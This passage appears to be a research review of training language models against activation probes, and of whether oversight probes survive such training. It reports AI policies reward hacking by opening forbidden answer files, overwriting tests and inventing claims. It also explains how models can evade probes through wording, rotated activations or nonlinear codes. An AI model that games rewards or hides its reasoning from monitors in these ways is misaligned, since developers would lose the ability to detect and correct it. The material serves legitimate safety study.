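Papadatos and Freedman chose λ so that the second term varied three quarters as much as the first. They then asked a chat model for feedback on 300 poems, sometimes adding that the user liked or disliked the poem, and kept the highest-scoring of up to 32 responses. As the number of responses grew, the user's opinion affected the feedback more under the original reward and less under the new one. This was a mild test, because they trained no policy and picking the best of 32 responses produces at most about 2.5 nats of divergence.

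In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight model from Google, to make fewer false claims in long factual answers. Checking such claims requires a stronger model with web search, which is too slow and expensive to run at every training step. So they paid for a set of checks once and trained probes on a frozen copy of Gemma to predict the verdicts.

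When one probe flags a doubtful claim, the policy maintains, retracts or corrects it. Two more probes, which read the frozen copy, score the retractions and corrections. The copy also generates a written assessment of whether the text is legible and on topic, and the reward is the product of all three scores. Computing rewards this way cost about $3,800 over the first 300 steps. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using the stronger model would have cost $344,000.

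The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, but most of that reduction came from monitoring and correcting the policy's answers. Inserting corrections while the policy was still writing made the rest of its answer more accurate, which accounts for 35 of the 58 points. The corrections and retractions themselves account for 13, and the policy making fewer false claims unaided accounts for only 10. The untrained model's hallucinations fell by roughly 31% when it had the same monitoring and inserted its own corrections.

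The 10 points appear to reflect a real change in behaviour. The trained policy made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), and another model preferred its answers to the original's 50.9% of the time. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's own summary of the work, attributes the result to the policy learning "tokens that score well on the probes, rather than activations that hack them". The experiment is consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it, because Prasad and colleagues didn't train a comparison policy using probes that read that policy's own activations. They also acknowledge that more optimization could change the outcome.

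### Rewarding useful training tasks

Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, used a frozen reader to train a model that writes tasks for other models. A task is most useful for reinforcement learning when the solver, the model that will train on it, sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. For mathematics and code, they counted a task as useful if the solver succeeded in one, two or three of eight attempts. Measuring this directly means running the solver many times on every candidate task, and in software engineering a single attempt can take tens of minutes.

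They ran the solver on one batch of tasks and trained a probe to predict the results from a frozen model's activations. During reinforcement learning, valid tasks earned the probe's score and invalid ones a fixed penalty. Wolf, Watts and colleagues then ran the solver again on new tasks to measure how many were really useful:

| Task and solver | Useful before training | Useful after training |
|---|---|---|
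| Code puzzles, 3-billion-parameter solver | 10.1% | 20.0% |
| Code puzzles, 7-billion-parameter solver | 5.3% | 12.6% |
| Software bugs in unfamiliar projects, 27-billion-parameter solver | 9.8% | 19.6% |

These gains came from weak probes, whose balanced accuracy on held-out tasks was 59 to 66%, where guessing gives 50%. A generator trained on the solver's actual results reached only 14.0% on the first kind of puzzle, although it used 53,664 solver attempts, compared with 22,592 for the probe.

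The probe can read a frozen model from a different family than the policy. A probe on a frozen Qwen3.5-4B also worked as the reward for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Without any new tuning, the share of useful code puzzles rose from 5.2% to 9.6%, and the share of useful mathematics problems rose from 7.4% to 26.4%.

But the generators also became repetitive. With the 3-billion-parameter solver, about 74% of the code puzzles after training were on one topic, sorting and ordering, while the most common topic before training had covered 32%. Individual puzzles were more useful, so the higher probe scores reflected a real improvement, but the reward scored each task separately and did not include variety. Using the lower of two probes' scores reduced the concentration only to 69%, and the share of useful puzzles fell to 17.3%. With the larger solver, the same change reduced the concentration more, from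 67% to 54%. Weakening the KL penalty made the concentration worse, and one mathematics run with a low penalty weight collapsed completely.

### Three readers on the same task

Much of the evidence for frozen readers comes from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools and so has a commercial interest in training on model internals. Fel, Prasad and their colleagues work there, as does one author of the task-generator study. Latent Space says Goodfire's head of product works on turning interpretability research into a platform and real-world deployments, and The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* reports that the company raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Goodfire's papers also report several results that count against the method.

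Fel and colleagues compared attached, detached and frozen readers on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Their policy, Qwen3.5-9B, was given only an interval containing the target. A separate file held the exact number, and the prompt forbade opening it. A correct solution earned 1 point on the first attempt and 0.9 on the second, so the policy could score higher by opening the file.

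The penalty used an activation direction linked to forbidden actions or reward hacking. Fel and colleagues took each response's highest score, compared it with the scores of the other 31 responses to the same prompt, and subtracted up to 0.4 times the standardized difference from the reward. The frozen reader was a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B, with its own direction.

Without a penalty, the share of responses that peeked rose from 15% to 100% within ten updates. A penalty along a random direction made no difference. With any of the three readers, peeking nearly disappeared within about ten updates, and by the end the policy solved 96 to 98% of the puzzles without opening the file. Discarding the responses that peeked worked in only one of three runs.

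On Countdown itself, freezing the reader did not improve behaviour. All three versions keep the sampling term, which makes peeking less likely, and that was enough here even with the score attached. The versions differ much more in how well the original probe works afterwards, which the next section covers. The solutions were honest only in a narrow sense. The target was always the lowest number in the interval, so a policy could also earn full reward by learning that pattern, which the penalty didn't cover.

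A difference did appear when Fel and colleagues gave the trained policies chess puzzles, again with the answer in a forbidden file. Policies trained without a penalty opened the file 99% of the time, while those trained with one almost never did. The penalized policies solved 48 to 60% of the puzzles without opening the file if the probe had read the policy during training, and 71% if it had read the frozen model. The frozen model was also almost four times as large, so the higher solve rate could come from freezing, from the larger model being a better reader, or from both.

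### Harmlessness from a frozen copy

For harmful responses, Fel and colleagues reused the models, data and KL term of Libon and colleagues. This time the frozen model was a true copy of the starting policy, and its score was the only reward for better behaviour. The scoring direction was the difference between the copy's average activations on harmful and safe answers. The researchers penalized each token for the harm in the tokens that followed, with more distant tokens counting less.

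They compared checkpoints that kept at least 95% of the original model's performance on standard tests and answered at least 80% of a set of safe requests. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, harmfulness fell from about 0.7 to 0.01 on both models with the frozen reader. Continuously updated probes with an attached score reached 0.16 and 0.19, and no setting of their strength got below 0.15 while meeting both conditions. The next table gives results on requests that played no part in choosing the checkpoints:

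| Training signal | Mistral 7B: harmfulness, safe requests answered | Llama 3 8B, refusals removed: harmfulness, safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.73, 91% | 0.72, 89% |
| Updated probe on the policy, attached | 0.21, 91% | 0.30, 86% |
| Updated direction on the policy, detached | 0.01, 72% | 0.02, 73% |
| Fixed direction on a frozen copy | 0.01, 67% | 0.03, 81% |

The comparison matches the methods on standard tests but not on how often the models refuse requests. Mistral with the frozen reader refused about a third of the new safe requests, which is more than the "few more refusals" that Fel and colleagues mention. Each setting had only one run.

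The third row also weakens the case for freezing. A detached score on the moving policy, with the direction refitted after every update, reduced harmfulness just as much. Most of the improvement over the attached probe must therefore come from something other than freezing, possibly the choice of direction. Fel and colleagues also tried linear probes and the set of non-linear probes that Libon and colleagues had used on the same frozen copy. When the evaluation supplied a compliant opening for the response, harmfulness was 0.31 to 0.44 with those probes and 0.02 to 0.04 with the difference of averages.

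Their explanation is that a direction needs different properties to work well as a classifier than as a reward. A classifier separates two groups best if it discounts any direction in which activations vary for unrelated reasons, even if harmful content also moves them that way. The difference of averages keeps everything that changes with harmful content, so it may be a better signal to train on even if it is a less accurate detector.

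Typical harmfulness also depended on how many subsequent tokens each token was penalized for. It was between 0.02 and 0.07 when the span was roughly 1 to 10 tokens, and between 0.09 and 0.19 when it was about 100 tokens, because the longer span spread the penalty over the whole opening of the response.

### What a frozen reader cannot see

When the probe and the copy it reads are both frozen, they form a single frozen reward model. The policy can still find texts that this model scores wrongly, or as Fel and colleagues put it, "the pressure moves to the text". The section on fixed scorers covers how such errors grow under optimization.

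Fel and colleagues saw this when they trained longer. After 400 updates on Mistral and 1,000 on Llama, harmfulness was still about 0.01, but answers to harmful requests had grown into moralizing monologues or chains of refusal phrases that ran to the length limit. The policies answered only 40% and 58% of safe requests. They conclude that a KL or length constraint must still limit the policy. Their runs already had a KL term, but it covered only harmless exchanges and so placed no direct limit on the answers that degenerated.

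Internal scores can also rise without any change in what developers care about. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* reports on a simulated robot-control model in which some internal features were associated with success. Choosing among candidate actions by those features raised the internal reward far above that of random choices, but the robot did not succeed more often.

A frozen copy also doesn't learn what the policy learns during training. If the policy learns a new fact and then lies about it, the copy's activations may look the same as for a sincere statement. Wolf, Watts and colleagues raise a related problem with their own method, which is that the probe's predictions can become less reliable as the policy moves further from the texts used to fit the probe.

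A deeper limit is that a frozen copy's score for a single output cannot show why the policy produced it. Fel and colleagues give the example of a model that screens résumés. A separate reader can detect that a résumé mentions the applicant's gender, but not whether the screening score depends on it. If two policies both give an applicant 6 out of 10, one because of experience and the other because of gender, their outputs are identical, and so are the copy's activations. Comparing scores across many applicants might expose the difference. The same limit applies to a plan or motive that affects the policy's activations but leaves no trace in its text. To penalize what a model relies on, Fel and colleagues return to reading the model in training, whose activations training can change.

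## Keeping oversight probes out of training

Developers also read a finished model's activations to check for problems that its text may not reveal. A probe already used as a training penalty may be a poor tool for this check, so some critics want to keep oversight probes out of training.

### The case for holding probes back

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, gave the argument its best-known form in a March 2025 essay, "The Most Forbidden Technique". Steven Byrnes quotes the core of it in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*. An AI produces a final output X by some method M, and developers can analyse M with an interpretability technique T, such as a probe. Mowshowitz's rule is "You train on [X]. Only [X]. Never [M], never [T]." Developers rely on T to detect misbehaviour, but training on T teaches the model to defeat it, so T fails when they most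 need it.

A quiet probe is good evidence only if a misbehaving model would probably have set it off. Suppose developers think there is a 50% chance that a model deceives its users, and their probe stays quiet for 99% of honest models and 5% of deceptive ones. If it stays quiet, the chance of deception falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.99), or about 5%. Now suppose they had trained against the probe, and it stays quiet for 95% of the models that are still deceptive after such training. Starting from the same 50%, a quiet probe leaves the chance of deception at 0.95/(0.95 + 0.99), or about 49%. The training may have made deception less likely, but the developers can't use the probe to find out whether it did.

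Developers can undermine a probe without putting it in the loss. Fel and colleagues warn that developers put indirect pressure on monitoring when they adjust rewards or training settings in response to the hacks they observe. Rerunning training until a probe doesn't flag the model has a similar effect. If only one run in 100 produces an honest model, the probe in the example will pass about five deceptive models for every honest one, even though no run was trained against it.

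Byrnes agrees with Mowshowitz about large language models but allows two exceptions. One is an interpretability method so thorough that a model could not hide anything from it, which Byrnes considers a long shot. The other is a brain-like design that updates beliefs and desires separately. A probe could then read the beliefs while its score changed only the desires, so training would not directly alter what the probe reads. Byrnes concedes in a later note that if this system finds by chance a deceptive plan that doesn't trigger the probe, the reward will still teach it to repeat that plan. A detached score in a language model has the same problem.

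### Keeping some checks independent

Libon and colleagues side with the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who argued in February 2026 for more research into both what developers could gain by training on a model's internals and how much this would damage the tools for inspecting them. Defenders of this work point out that every training signal is a proxy. Developers train with reward models that read only outputs, even though the model being trained can exploit them. On this view, developers may train on some internal measures as long as they keep others, which fail in different ways, out of training. The danger comes from training on one method after another until no independent check remains.

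A held-out probe gives more protection when its mistakes differ from those of the probe used in training. Suppose two probes each miss 10% of deceptive responses, and training against the first steers the model toward deceptive responses that it misses. The second probe still catches 90% of those responses if the two probes' errors are independent, but none if both probes miss the same responses.

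Critics reply that developers who train on outputs can still inspect the activations behind them, but training on activations leaves no earlier stage to inspect. They also doubt that companies will wait for evidence. A method that appears to cure reward hacking is useful immediately, so a company might adopt it before anyone has established which checks still work.

Refitting a probe throughout training could be riskier than freezing it. After training against a frozen probe, developers may be able to fit a new one that works. Constant refitting trains the model against each new probe in turn, which might eventually produce a model that no linear probe can read.

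### Five levels of monitoring

Whether monitoring survives training depends on how much of the original monitor developers are willing to replace. Fel and colleagues distinguish five levels:

| Level | What developers may change | What a good result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Same probe | Nothing | The monitor from before training still works |
| Linear refit | The probe's direction | A linear probe can still read the property at that layer |
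| Nonlinear refit | The type of probe as well | The layer still carries the information in some form |
| Another layer | The layer as well | The information is available somewhere in the model |
| Another model | The model that the probe reads as well | The text reveals the property, whatever the trained model represents |

Most of the measurements below use AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random bad example above a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on the cutoff for flagging an example, so if training lowers every score by the same amount, AUROC stays the same but a monitor using the old cutoff may never flag anything.

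In one experiment with bird photographs, the first three levels gave very different answers. Fel and colleagues trained an image model while erasing, at one layer, the information about each photograph's background that a linear probe could read. At that layer, the original probe's AUROC was 0.44 and a linear refit reached only 0.59, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Linear probes worked again within two layers. (The next section explains how a model comes to store information this way.)

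### Measurements after training

Fel and colleagues also tested the language models from their experiments on reward hacking and harmfulness. They took texts that played no part in fitting the probes, ran each trained model over them, and compared the original probe with a new linear one:

| Experiment | Original probe before training | Original probe after training | New linear probe after training |
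|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, attached score (balanced accuracy) | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.97 to 0.98 |
| Reward hacking, detached score or frozen reader (balanced accuracy) | 0.98 | 0.87 to 0.90 | 0.97 to 0.98 |
| Harmfulness, attached score, within 50 updates (AUROC) | 0.87 | 0.58 to 0.64 | 0.84 to 0.86 |

Balanced accuracy averages the shares of good and bad examples that the probe classifies correctly, so it depends on the cutoff. Some of the fall to 0.57 could come from a shift in scores that a new cutoff would correct. Such a shift can't explain the harmfulness result, because AUROC measures only how the probe ranks examples.

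The harmfulness probe lost about the same amount of accuracy whether Fel and colleagues froze it or refitted it during training. When they used the same probe as a reward, with no gradient through its score, the original probe's AUROC stayed at 0.84 to 0.86. To isolate the gradient's effect, they started with a penalty computed on a frozen copy, then added one that passed gradients through the original probe's score on the policy's own activations. The added penalty lowered that probe's AUROC by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74.

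Longer training made the original probe misleading. After 400 updates with an attached score, its AUROC on Mistral was 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. New linear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87 across the layers. Nonlinear probes added only 0.02 to 0.04, about as much as they added on a model trained without any harm penalty. The model had therefore probably not moved the information into a form that only nonlinear probes can read.

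The original probe degraded less in an experiment on sycophancy. Fel and colleagues trained a model on preference pairs while penalizing how much its preferences depended on an internal sycophancy direction. The original direction's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, and a new linear probe separated the examples perfectly.

Libon and colleagues fitted new linear probes to the models they had trained against continuously updated probes, and tested them on 250 unused examples of each class:

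| Training | Mistral, harmfulness | Llama, harmfulness | Qwen, honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Single probe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Set of 16 non-linear probes | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

In the harmfulness runs with frozen probes, new probes did about equally well, at 0.85 to 0.90. Constant refitting did not make the models harder to read in these runs, which lasted only 50 updates for harmfulness and 30 for honesty. However, some later layers did become harder to read when Libon and colleagues fitted a new probe from scratch after every update. The table doesn't show this because each figure comes from the best layer.

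### Probes that never entered training

A probe can also lose accuracy when it has no part in training. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) compares several ways of training Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, to reply to toxic internet comments. In the preference runs, the original model wrote five responses to each comment. Either a text classifier or one or more probes picked the least and most toxic responses, and direct preference optimization trained the model to prefer the least toxic one. In the imitation runs, the model learned to predict toxic comments, with or without a penalty from frozen probes.

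They measured AUROC for the probes used in training, for held-out probes fitted to other data before training, and for new probes fitted afterwards:

| Training | Toxic responses | Probes used in training | Held-out probes | New probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs from the text classifier | 11% | none | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preference pairs from one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
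| Preference pairs from ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Imitation, no penalty | 38% | none (0.974 for the same probes) | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Imitation, penalty from one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Imitation, penalty from ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The probes did worst after training with the text classifier, which never used activations. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing pairs by probe score encourages the model to keep the features the probe reads. But the pairs were chosen before training began, so no gradient passed through the probe scores. That alone could explain why the probes stayed accurate, though not why they did worse after the classifier run. Each setting had only one run, and Wehner and Fritz call the results noisy.

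*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger drop after reinforcement learning. The models wrote short programs and could see the test case that would score them. Because longer programs were penalised, writing the expected answer directly into the program earned the most reward. Although the training signal included no probe, the AUROC of general deception probes on this behaviour fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. A new probe fitted to examples of the behaviour scored 1.00. The models had also become more likely to call such shortcuts acceptable, so they may no longer have represented them as deceptive.

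These results weaken a strict version of Mowshowitz's rule. Keeping a probe out of training removes the direct pressure to defeat it, but the probe may still need refitting.

### Refitting needs examples of the bad behaviour

Developers need labelled examples of good and bad behaviour to refit a probe. Examples of harmfulness are easy to label because people can recognize a harmful answer by reading it. Libon and colleagues could also reuse the same labels throughout training.

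Deception is harder to label because the label depends on what the model believes. The same sentence can be a lie from one model and an honest mistake from another. Researchers often get around this by instructing a model to lie, but instructed lies may differ from the lies that oversight needs to catch. Libon and colleagues fitted honesty probes to instructed lies and tested them on MASK, which measures lying under pressure. The AUROC was only 0.73 before training against probes and 0.69 to 0.72 afterwards. The near-perfect honesty figures in the earlier table were measured on new examples of the same instructed lying.

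Training a model to be easier for a probe to read may not solve this. *Inverting the Most Forbidden Technique* describes a small experiment that fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to make its lies in role-playing scenarios more visible to a probe. The probe got better at detecting lies in role-playing examples left out of training, but worse at detecting other kinds of deception. Training fewer added weights reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it.

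A handful of confirmed cases isn't enough to show whether a probe has learned anything. A linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 weights, so it can almost always separate 20 examples perfectly, even if their labels are random. Successful training also makes such cases rarer in the model's own output. Wehner and Fritz fitted each probe to 500 responses, which would include about 115 toxic ones at the original model's rate of 23% but only 55 at 11%.

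Developers may have no confirmed examples of a behaviour they only suspect, such as a hidden plan that the model has never acted on. They then have to rely on the original probe or on examples of something similar, and Taufeeque and colleagues' results suggest that either can fail.

### What a held-out probe can establish

If a new probe can separate harmful from harmless text, the model still represents the difference, but this doesn't show how the model behaves. Fel and colleagues point out that a model must recognize a harmful request in order to refuse it, so a probe should often still find the difference in a well-behaved model. Wehner and Fritz likewise could not tell whether their preference training had removed toxic reasoning or only toxic output.

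An alarm from a new probe doesn't prove bad behaviour either. After Libon and colleagues trained a Llama model, it turned a harmful request into a harmless dessert recipe, but a newly fitted probe still gave its highest scores to the word "bomb".

Fel and colleagues tested their reward-hacking probes on responses that the original model had written. The trained policies had almost stopped opening the forbidden file, so they produced few examples of cheating themselves. The high refit scores mean that the policies still represent the old form of cheating when they read it, but a policy that invents a new form might represent the new form differently.

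Probes with very different weights can still make the same mistakes. Wehner and Fritz fitted ten probes to separate samples, and the average cosine similarity between the probes' weights was only 0.25, where 1 would mean identical directions. But the same text classifier labelled all the samples. If it labelled sarcastic text as sincere, for example, all ten probes could learn that mistake, including any that developers had kept out of training.

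## Can a model change what a probe reads without changing what it does?

Advocates of frozen readers think only a separate copy of the model can stop a policy from lowering its score by representing the same text differently. Others expect the representation to change and refit the probe to follow it. A third group argues that most of the danger goes away if no gradient flows through the score.

### A quarter turn

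Suppose one layer computes the activations h = W·x and the next computes r·h. Take any matrix A that has an inverse, and replace W with A·W and r with r·A⁻¹. The output stays the same, because

> (r·A⁻¹) · (A·W·x) = r·W·x

The activations have changed from h to A·h, however, so a fixed probe gives a different score.

A model can change a probe's score without changing its own output, as an example with two activations shows. Suppose a harmful text gives h = (3, 1), and the probe subtracts 1 from the first number, for a score of 2. The next layer doubles the first number and adds the second, which gives 7. A quarter turn changes the activations to (−1, 3), and the probe's score drops to −2. If the next layer instead doubles the second number and subtracts the first, it still gives 7. Everything after that is unchanged, so the model writes the same text with the same probabilities. The hinge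 penalty that Libon and colleagues used would fall from 3 to 0.

A refit probe can compensate in the same way, here by subtracting 1 from the second number to get the old score of 2. The original probe no longer works after the turn, but a new linear probe can still recover all the same information.

An exact turn is harder in a real language model because each layer adds its output to a running total that all later layers read. Every matrix that writes to or reads from this total has to change, including the output head. But if the turn involves only two directions, each matrix needs only a rank-two update, which LoRA's small added matrices can express.

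The symmetry shows that a model can change what the probe reads without changing what it does, but not that training will find such a model. If the score is attached, its gradient pushes training toward one. The rotation lowers the penalty and leaves the task reward unchanged, so nothing in the objective opposes it.

### What blocks the turn

The usual KL penalty doesn't help here, because it compares output probabilities, which haven't changed. Freezing the later weights helps because they can no longer adapt to the turned activations. In the example, the next layer would then output 2 × (−1) + 3 = 1 instead of 7, and the model's behaviour would change.

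If the frozen weights map some directions to zero, the model can still change its activations along those directions without changing the frozen layer's output. The activations (−1, 9) also give 7 in the original next layer, but the probe's score is −2. A second frozen output that combined the two numbers differently would prevent this. Lin and Sun's frozen output head gives such protection only at the last layer.

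Developers can also penalize changes to the activations themselves. One version treats each activation vector as the centre of a bell curve with standard deviation 1 in every direction. The KL divergence between the old and new curves is then half the squared distance between their centres. The quarter turn would have a divergence of (4² + 2²)/2 = 10 nats, and the move to (−1, 9) would have a divergence of 40 nats. Such a penalty applies only to the texts developers compute it on, and it also discourages useful changes to the activations.

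A frozen reader avoids the problem because the policy's activations never enter the score.

### Why a removed concept comes back

If a penalty covers one concept and the task still rewards its use, training can get around the penalty by moving that concept alone, without rotating all the activations. Fel and colleagues show how this happens in a two-layer linear model. Its input contains several core features, which the model should use, and one unwanted feature u. The first layer produces activations, and a projection P removes the direction that encodes u, which is the limiting case of a very strong penalty. A linear head w then predicts the answer from what remains.

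Let W_u be the first layer's weights on u, and δ the prediction error. Training changes these weights at the rate

> dW_u/dt = −(P·w) × average of (δ · u)

The first factor, P·w, is the part of the head that remains after the projection. It can't be zero, because the head reads the core features through it. The second factor is also large at first, because the predictions have just lost everything that u contributed. Neither factor depends on how well the activations currently encode u, so even after a perfect removal, a new encoding starts to grow at the first step along P·w, the direction the head already reads. The old encoding receives no gradient and doesn't change.

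Suppose, for example, that u has variance 1, is unrelated to the core features, and originally had a coefficient of 2 in the predictions, and that P·w has length 1. With squared-error loss, one step of size 0.1 brings the coefficient back to 0.2, a tenth of its old value.

The push fades as the model recovers its performance, and it doesn't arise if u doesn't help with the task. If u overlaps with the core features, stopping early can help, because the model first makes up for the loss by relying more on those features. In a simplified version of the theory with a correlation of 0.95, the best stopping point recovers 98% of the lost performance with 53% of the old reliance on u. If u were unrelated to the core features, recovering that much would take 86% of the old reliance.

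### Moving and erasing a background

Fel and colleagues then tested a real image model, DINOv2, on Waterbirds, the bird photographs mentioned earlier. In all 2,066 training pictures, landbirds appeared on land and waterbirds on water, so the labels gave the model no reason to prefer the bird to the background. The test pictures showed each of 256 birds on both backgrounds. The main measure was worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. Ordinary training reached 51.6%.

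They estimated the background direction v from 64 birds, each shown on both land and water, by averaging the difference in activations. They then penalized the classifier's dependence on v. One penalty, which they call Gradient, squares the rate at which the class score s changes as the activations move along v:

> (∇s · v)²

Another, Gradient × Input, also takes into account how far the activations h already extend along v:

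> [(∇s · v) · (h · v)]²

With all layers trainable and v recomputed every 100 steps, these penalties and several variants raised worst-group accuracy to between 93 and 97.7%.

Recomputing v mattered because when the researchers kept it fixed, accuracy rose, but the model began to encode the background along a new direction that the penalty didn't cover. They tried three refresh intervals for the Gradient × Input penalty, with ten runs each. With a refresh every 50 steps, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to about 95% after the first refresh and stayed there. With a refresh every 500 or 5,000 steps, the classifier's dependence on the background could grow back between refreshes, and accuracy temporarily dropped further after a refresh.

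The right interval between refreshes depends on the learning rate and on how much the background helps with the task. Each refresh also renews the pressure to move the background, because it removes information the classifier had started to use again.

Keeping v up to date prevents this, but the model can still satisfy the penalty in two ways. The classifier can stop using the background, or the earlier layers can stop encoding it. Under the Gradient penalty, the activations for land and water pictures stayed separate, and the original probe could still read the background almost perfectly. Under Gradient × Input, the activations merged, and even a new nonlinear probe couldn't read the background. The information was actually erased, so the classifier couldn't use it either. Erasing a concept that developers want to monitor, such as harmfulness, would be a loss even if behaviour improved.

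The difference comes from the factor h · v, which the earlier layers control directly. Fel and colleagues varied how much gradient could flow through it. The background stayed readable when little or no gradient could flow. The outcome changed sharply at a critical amount, above which the probe failed, and stronger penalties lowered that amount.

### A code that linear probes miss

A concept can also remain in the activations in a form that no linear probe can read. In the previous section's example, the erasure method LEACE made the average activations for land and water photographs equal. The land and water activations still varied around that average in different directions, and the nonlinear probe could use this difference.

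For example, suppose the unwanted feature u and a core feature c are each +1 or −1, and the model stores c and the product c·u. The stored pair is (1, 1) or (−1, −1) when u is +1, and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) when u is −1. Both groups average (0, 0), and every linear probe for u has an AUROC of 0.5. But the next layer can add the two numbers and take the absolute value, which gives 2 when u is +1 and 0 when u is −1. A linear probe can then read u from the result.

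A small network learned to use a code of roughly this kind when Fel and colleagues kept recomputing the projection that removed u. The outcome depended on how often they did this:

| Projection recomputed | Variation in u that a linear probe explains | Accuracy after a fresh removal |
|---|---|---|
| Every 20 steps or less often | 90 to 93% | About 50% |
| Every 10 steps or more often | At most 1.4% | 80% |

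The best possible accuracy was 80.6% with u and 65.2% without it. With slow refits, the network kept rebuilding an ordinary linear encoding, and removing that encoding also removed some of the core features that shared its direction. With fast refits, the network kept using u almost fully through the nonlinear code. A nonlinear probe explained 99% of the variation in u.

This result is a warning for anyone who relies on frequent linear refits, but the experiment favoured such a code. The network needed u for its best accuracy, whereas a language model can satisfy a harmfulness penalty by writing something else. Decoding the code also requires a later nonlinear layer. With only a linear head after the projection, accuracy fell to 50%. The language models in the harmfulness experiments showed little sign of such a code.

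Training Mistral with an attached score turned the harmfulness direction (the difference between average activations on harmful and safe answers) by up to 62 degrees. Training with a reward from a frozen copy also turned it, by about 50 degrees, yet the original probe's AUROC was still 0.84. A probe can still work after a large turn if enough of the difference remains along the probe's direction. If the probe pointed exactly along the original harmfulness direction, a 50-degree turn would leave 64% of the difference along the probe's direction.

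The attached score also made the activations longer. Training ignored any token whose activations were more than twice the original model's typical length, and in long runs some tokens' activations grew past that limit. Those tokens received no penalty, so a low penalty no longer meant that the probe had scored them favorably.

### Is it enough to block the gradient?

Detaching the score leaves only the sampling term of the two-term gradient from the section on frozen readers. This term changes each weight according to how that weight affects the probabilities of responses. An exact quarter turn changes none of these probabilities, so the sampling term has no component in that direction.

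In 2026, participants in an online forum debated how much this protects real models. Taufeeque and colleagues had reported that a detached score added no pressure to disguise activations. Supporters of this view said that a reward can encourage responses the probe misses, but can't encourage different activations for the same response. Reinforcement learning compares many responses but uses only one set of weights at a time, so it never compares the model with a version whose activations have changed.

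Critics answered that reinforcement learning is designed to optimize things that have no usable gradient. On their view, detaching the score slows evasion but doesn't prevent it. A language model's earlier words are also part of its input, so they affect its later activations. If some wording leads to activations that the probe doesn't flag, responses with that wording get higher rewards and become more common. One critic imagined a probe that misses a lie in only one of 10,000 responses. A run of 100,000 responses would still contain about ten such lies at the starting rate, and training could reinforce each of them.

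The critics also thought the published runs were too short to be reassuring. Another participant suspected that a detached score could do more damage than an attached one, because the policy might learn to evade probes in general instead of exploiting one probe's weak point.

Both sides can be right, because the same weights affect both which response the policy chooses and the activations that response produces. For example, a policy might write an exploit either plainly or with reassuring comments. The plain version initially scores 4 on the probe and the commented version 2. A single weight k, which starts at zero, sets the odds of the commented version over the plain one to eᵏ and lowers the probe's score for both by k. Training with a detached penalty raises k, because the commented version's penalty is smaller. By the time that version makes up 95% of the exploits, k is about 2.9, and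 the plain version scores about 1.1 instead of 4, with no change to its text.

In this example, no gradient went through the score and nothing rewarded the lower reading of the plain version, which was a side effect of learning to write comments. If k had raised the scores instead, the same training would have made the probe more sensitive. The mathematics therefore rules out a direct push toward hidden changes, but only experiments can show which side effects occur.

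### Probe penalties without a gradient

Wong and colleagues provide the most direct test so far. They penalized Qwen3-4B using probes on its current activations, which they consider the most realistic arrangement for large-scale training, and did not backpropagate through the score. They ran each setting with ten random seeds, which changed the order of the training problems. The KL penalty had a weight of only 0.001.

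They built two environments in addition to the coding one described earlier. In the first, the policy answers medical questions in which the patient suggests a diagnosis, and half of these suggestions are wrong. An answer that matches a physician's earns 1 point, and one that matches a wrong suggestion earns half a point. In the second, the policy writes short biographies. The reward gives double weight to the number of factual claims, so the policy can score well by inventing them.

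The coding runs used a probe trained on unrelated examples of deception. It read layer 22 of 36 and scored each response from 0 to 1. A score above a fixed threshold brought a penalty as large as the reward for a correct program. Before the runs began, the probe ranked test-overwriting programs above others 84% of the time, but the threshold flagged only about half of them. Most runs still ended in reward hacking.

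To find out why the probe missed exploits, the researchers also applied it to the original model's activations for the same programs. If the probe missed an exploit in those activations too, the policy had evaded it through wording. Any further drop in detection on the trained policy's activations was due to representation drift. In every run with a probe penalty, the policy first evaded the probe through wording, and its representations drifted only after exploits had become the dominant behaviour.

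The early exploits therefore succeeded with text that the probe also missed when it read the original model's activations. Running the probe on a frozen copy would probably not have stopped them, but it would have kept the later drift from weakening the penalty further.

The amount of drift depended on the probe's training data:

| Probe used in the penalty | Reward hacking | Average drift (95% confidence interval) |
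|---|---|---|
| Trained on unrelated deception | In most runs | −0.24 (−0.37 to −0.12) |
| Trained on this exploit, seven new seeds | Suppressed | −0.32 (−0.36 to −0.27) |
| Trained on this exploit, same three seeds | None | 0.0 (−0.01 to 0.01) |

The second and third rows use the same probe, trained on programs from three earlier runs that had learned the exploit without monitoring. When Wong and colleagues repeated those three runs with the probe in place, hacking never took hold and the probe's scores did not drift. With new seeds, the probe still suppressed hacking, but its scores drifted at least as much as the unrelated probe's. The lack of hacking therefore did not show that the scores had stayed the same. The researchers doubt that repeating runs to get such a closely matched probe would be practical in large-scale training.

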